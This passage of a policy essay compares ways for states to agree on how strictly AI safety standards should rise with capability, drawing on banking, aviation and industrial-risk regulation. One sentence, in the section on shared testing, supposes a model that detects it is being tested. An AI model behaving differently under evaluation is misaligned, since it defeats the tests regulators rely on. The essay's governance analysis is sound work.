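A steep gradient alone helps South only temporarily. South catches up while North waits, but then South has to wait too. It closes the gap permanently only if it can reuse what North has learned about proving safety, so South should ask for a steep gradient and for North to publish its methods.

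North would prefer the standard to rise gently with capability until its own model is approved, and steeply afterwards. Other countries should therefore be a little suspicious if a leading state becomes enthusiastic about strict standards just after its companies' models are approved.

South might also want the standard to rise steeply for everyone else but more leniently for itself. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that in military competition, the states behind the frontier may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety. Countries without frontier developers would mainly notice a longer wait for useful foreign models.

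### Sincere reasons to disagree

Two governments with nothing to gain from the choice could still disagree about how steeply the standard should rise, because they might measure harm against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies increasingly assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, but disagree about what the baseline should be.

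Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1% without AI, 4% with the models already in use, and 5% if a new model joins them. A government that compares the new model with existing ones will see one percentage point of added risk, while a government that compares it with a world without AI will see four. If each later model adds another point, the first government will see the same added risk each time, and the second will see it grow.

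The evidence can also be unclear. When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its safety policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. A cautious government could take this as a reason to require much more proof at the next tier, while a less cautious one could reply that nobody had shown the harm was growing.

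These honest differences are hard to tell from self-interest. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper, argues that promoters of AI have replaced society's limits on risk with the logic of an arms race, which lowers safety thresholds. That could explain why some governments want the standard to rise less steeply, but an argument that serves a state's interests can still be right.

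It helps to check whether a state applies its preferred gradient at home when doing so is burdensome. Dutch authorities once tried to apply their steep limit for industrial plants to Schiphol, the country's main airport, and found that the airport greatly exceeded it. DNV GL concluded that the limit didn't suit an airport because airports bring different benefits from industrial plants. That seems reasonable, but a foreign negotiator might wonder whether the Dutch would have made the same exception as readily for another country's airport.

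### The best case for each side

The best case for a steep gradient is that the top tier may include models that could end civilisation. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. If an unsafe model would kill everyone, Arden's 10% would mean about 800 million expected deaths, and even Belmar's 0.01% would mean about 800,000.

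They also admit that their treaty would give up America's lead in AI, so it is hard to dismiss their argument as American self-interest.

The strongest argument for a standard that rises only gently is that larger activities usually bring larger benefits as well as larger risks. DNV GL gives the example of passenger ships. A big ship can lose more people in one accident than a small one, but it also carries more people. If regulators held both to the same limit, owners might replace each big ship with several small ones, and the total risk could rise. Refusing to approve a capable AI model might similarly lead people to use many weaker models that receive less scrutiny.

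A standard that rises steeply also gives developers more reason to hide what their models can do, as Williams and Freund noted about Anthropic's old upper tiers. A government counting on a new model for its security would have even more reason to hide the model's capabilities.

The argument about ships is persuasive when society can recover from a failure, but much weaker when it can't. That suggests the standard should rise gently through the lower tiers and very steeply at the tier where the harm could be irreversible. The French rules for industrial accidents have roughly this shape. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the line above which France treats a risk as unacceptable has a slope of 1 for most accidents and a slope of 2 between the two worst classes. Arden and Belmar might accept something similar, but they would still have to agree on which harms are irreversible.

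### A minimum that states may exceed

States can also agree without choosing one gradient for everybody. Bank regulators did this after the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee, in which regulators from major economies write common banking rules, sorts the world's most important banks into four "buckets". To absorb losses, banks must hold extra capital equal to 1%, 1.5%, 2% or 2.5% of their assets, weighted by risk, with higher buckets requiring more. Countries may demand more than these amounts, as Mondaq explains. The BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, reports that one jurisdiction goes up to 4.5%.

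*Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* explains how the US Federal Reserve chose its own gradient. The failure of a giant bank would do more damage than the failure of an ordinary one, so the Federal Reserve sets the extra capital to bring the expected losses from the two closer together. If a giant bank's failure would do five times the damage, equal expected losses would require it to be one-fifth as likely. This is a slope of 1, the same as a fixed limit on expected harm. The Federal Reserve also considered other methods and found that all of them were "highly sensitive to a range of assumptions". Regulators have therefore agreed on minimum figures even though nobody can calculate the right ones exactly.

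The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes an empty bucket above the other four, with a requirement of 3.5%, meant to discourage banks from becoming even more important. An AI treaty could copy this by setting the standard of proof for a tier before any model reaches that tier. States would probably agree more easily while no company was waiting for approval.

A minimum sets the slowest rate at which any state's standard may rise with capability. Belmar could require more proof at home, but this would do little to protect it from models trained in Arden. If Arden approved ten models, each with an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was unsafe, however strict Belmar was. A minimum is therefore much more useful for harms that stay mostly inside one country.

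The same minimum can also be stricter in some countries than in others. The BIS found signs that some countries calculate banks' risks more cautiously than others, so two banks with the same percentage of capital could have different amounts of protection. Two AI regulators that both required 99% confidence would have the same problem if one estimated confidence more generously.

Companies may cite the international minimum when they argue for relaxing stricter national rules. When the Federal Reserve proposed revising its surcharges in 2026, the Financial Services Forum argued on behalf of large American banks, in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, that the changes didn't go far enough. It noted that even the lower surcharges it wanted would be above the Basel standard.

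The banking rules give some reassurance about evasion. *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) found only limited evidence that banks had changed their activities to avoid higher surcharges, although some activities grew more slowly when a bank was near a threshold. But half a percentage point of extra capital is a small increase, and an AI developer facing a two-year delay would have much more reason to stay just below a threshold.

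### The strictest state's standard, or any state's

States could instead require every training run to meet the strictest standard that any of them sets. This would give Belmar the gradient it wants and leave Arden with little reason to sign. Any government could also block a rival's training run by setting a standard that nobody could meet.

The strictest state may differ from tier to tier. In DNV GL's comparison, Italy's upper limit for road tunnels was four times as strict as Denmark's for accidents with at least one death. Denmark's limit tightened more steeply as the number of deaths rose, so the two were equal at four deaths, and Denmark's was 25 times as strict at 100. Treaty negotiators would have to find the strictest standard for each tier separately, and the combined result could be stricter than any one state wanted.

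Strict standards sometimes spread without a treaty. Trager and colleagues cite the EU's privacy law, which companies such as Apple and Google followed to keep access to the European market. A large market could put similar pressure on an AI company that wanted to sell there, but much less on a government training a model for its own use.

Under mutual recognition, by contrast, the shallower gradient would prevail. If Belmar had to accept any approval that Arden gave, developers would apply in Arden, where the standard rises less steeply. Aviation limits this danger with a shared minimum. China, for example, recognises foreign certificates for aircraft and crew only if they were issued under requirements at least as strict as those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

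For AI, it would be safer for states to accept each other's test results but make their own final decisions. Several countries already do this with medical devices, sharing audits of manufacturers while each decides which devices to approve. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical products, forbids its members to repeat each other's tests, so that no country can use extra testing to make approval harder. That rule would save AI developers money too, but Belmar would need an exception if it suspected that a model had detected that it was being tested.

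### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's rules and regulators met a shared minimum. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar plan, in which only countries with certified rules could import the best AI chips.

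Aviation is the closest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' safety oversight, and the American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short. Many governments also add their own requirements. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian flight from there crashed. The International Maritime Organization also audits countries, and foreign ports may refuse entry to ships from a country that fails.

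Certification doesn't settle how steep the gradient should be, and Trager and colleagues accept that states need some consensus on minimum standards first. But auditors could check whether a regulator applied the agreed gradient. They might compare ten approvals from each tier to see whether the evidence was stronger in higher tiers. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already examines both whether countries have the rules and whether they carry them out effectively.

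Enforcement would be weakest against the countries that matter most. Other states could hardly cut themselves off from both American and Chinese AI, and a country that makes its own chips would be hurt less by a ban on imports. Leading states would also worry that auditors might steal secrets. Trager and colleagues try to reduce this risk by letting each country's own regulator deal with its companies.

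### Agreeing on evidence instead of probabilities

Arden and Belmar may find it easier to agree on what a developer must submit than on an acceptable chance of error. They could require standard tests in the low tier, attacks by outside experts in the middle tier, and a controlled trial repeated by a second laboratory in the high tier. The evidence would become stronger with each tier, and neither state would have to accept the other's percentages.

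The Netherlands did something like this with its industrial plants. It valued comparable risk assessments more than exact ones, and since 2008 it has required plants to use one software package. But the package relied on average failure rates, so a plant that installed extra safety equipment got no credit for it, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. A fixed list of AI evidence could likewise discourage developers from inventing better tests.

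Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that countries regulating AI separately should try to harmonise their rules, "including standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom. But Anthropic acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

That difference could easily remain after the states sign a treaty. Suppose Arden and Belmar both promise to approve a middle-tier model only if its developer makes a "strong argument". A developer then submits a case that leaves a 3% chance of error. Arden, which accepts up to 10%, approves the model, and Belmar, which accepts only 0.1%, refuses. Both states have kept their promise, and they discover their disagreement only when the developer is ready to train.

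Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes the same objection to company policies. He asks who decides whether an argument is strong, and notes that a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough to it. He also sees a danger in giving governments an arbitrary veto. He concludes that such wording needs either a process people trust or much more concrete requirements.

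*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 criticism of an earlier version of the policy, applied what some call the LeCun test, named after an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still keep people safe at another company whose leaders don't take the danger seriously. A treaty has to pass a harder version of this test, because some of the governments applying it may be rivals.

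States could expose the disagreement early by having their regulators judge the same ten imaginary safety cases and comparing the decisions. They could also publish risk thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues define as one or more pairs of likelihood and severity. Several such pairs would show how steeply a government's standard rises. Some governments may prefer vague wording because it lets them sign. Vague wording is useful for starting talks, but dangerous if other states relax their precautions because they think they have an agreement.

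### Experts and scheduled reviews

If states can't agree on a gradient, they could let an expert body set and revise it. ICAO has technical panels that draw on aviation industry expertise. For AI, experts could study whether harms are growing faster than benefits, which is the main factual dispute between Arden and Belmar. They would be less suited to deciding how much risk a country should accept.

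States would also argue about who the experts should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten countries that its previous board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would give the leading states strong influence over a standard that mainly restricts their companies. Trager and colleagues add that requiring consensus tends to favour powerful states in practice, but those states might not join a body that could easily outvote them.

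A scheduled review makes it easier for a state to accept a gradient it dislikes, because the gradient is only temporary. Shearman & Sterling reports that the Basel Committee promised to review its bank rules every three years and, after consulting in 2017, left their basic structure unchanged. For AI, Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for states to meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold, and another to revise such thresholds every couple of months. Three years between reviews would be far too long for tiers based on compute. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, developers could match today's 10^27 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP by the first review.

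A gradient can also change between reviews without anyone deciding to change it. The Financial Services Forum complains that American bank surcharges rose because the economy grew while some numbers in the formula stayed fixed. The Federal Reserve has proposed adjusting the formula every year. Fixed compute tiers would instead loosen requirements over time, because increasingly capable models would qualify for the lower tiers, which have weaker standards of proof.

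The treaty would also have to specify what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the default were to keep the old gradient, and that gradient was Arden's, Arden could preserve it by rejecting every change. If the top tier closed until both states agreed to reopen it, Belmar could keep it closed by refusing. The states might therefore argue about this rule almost as fiercely as about the gradient itself.
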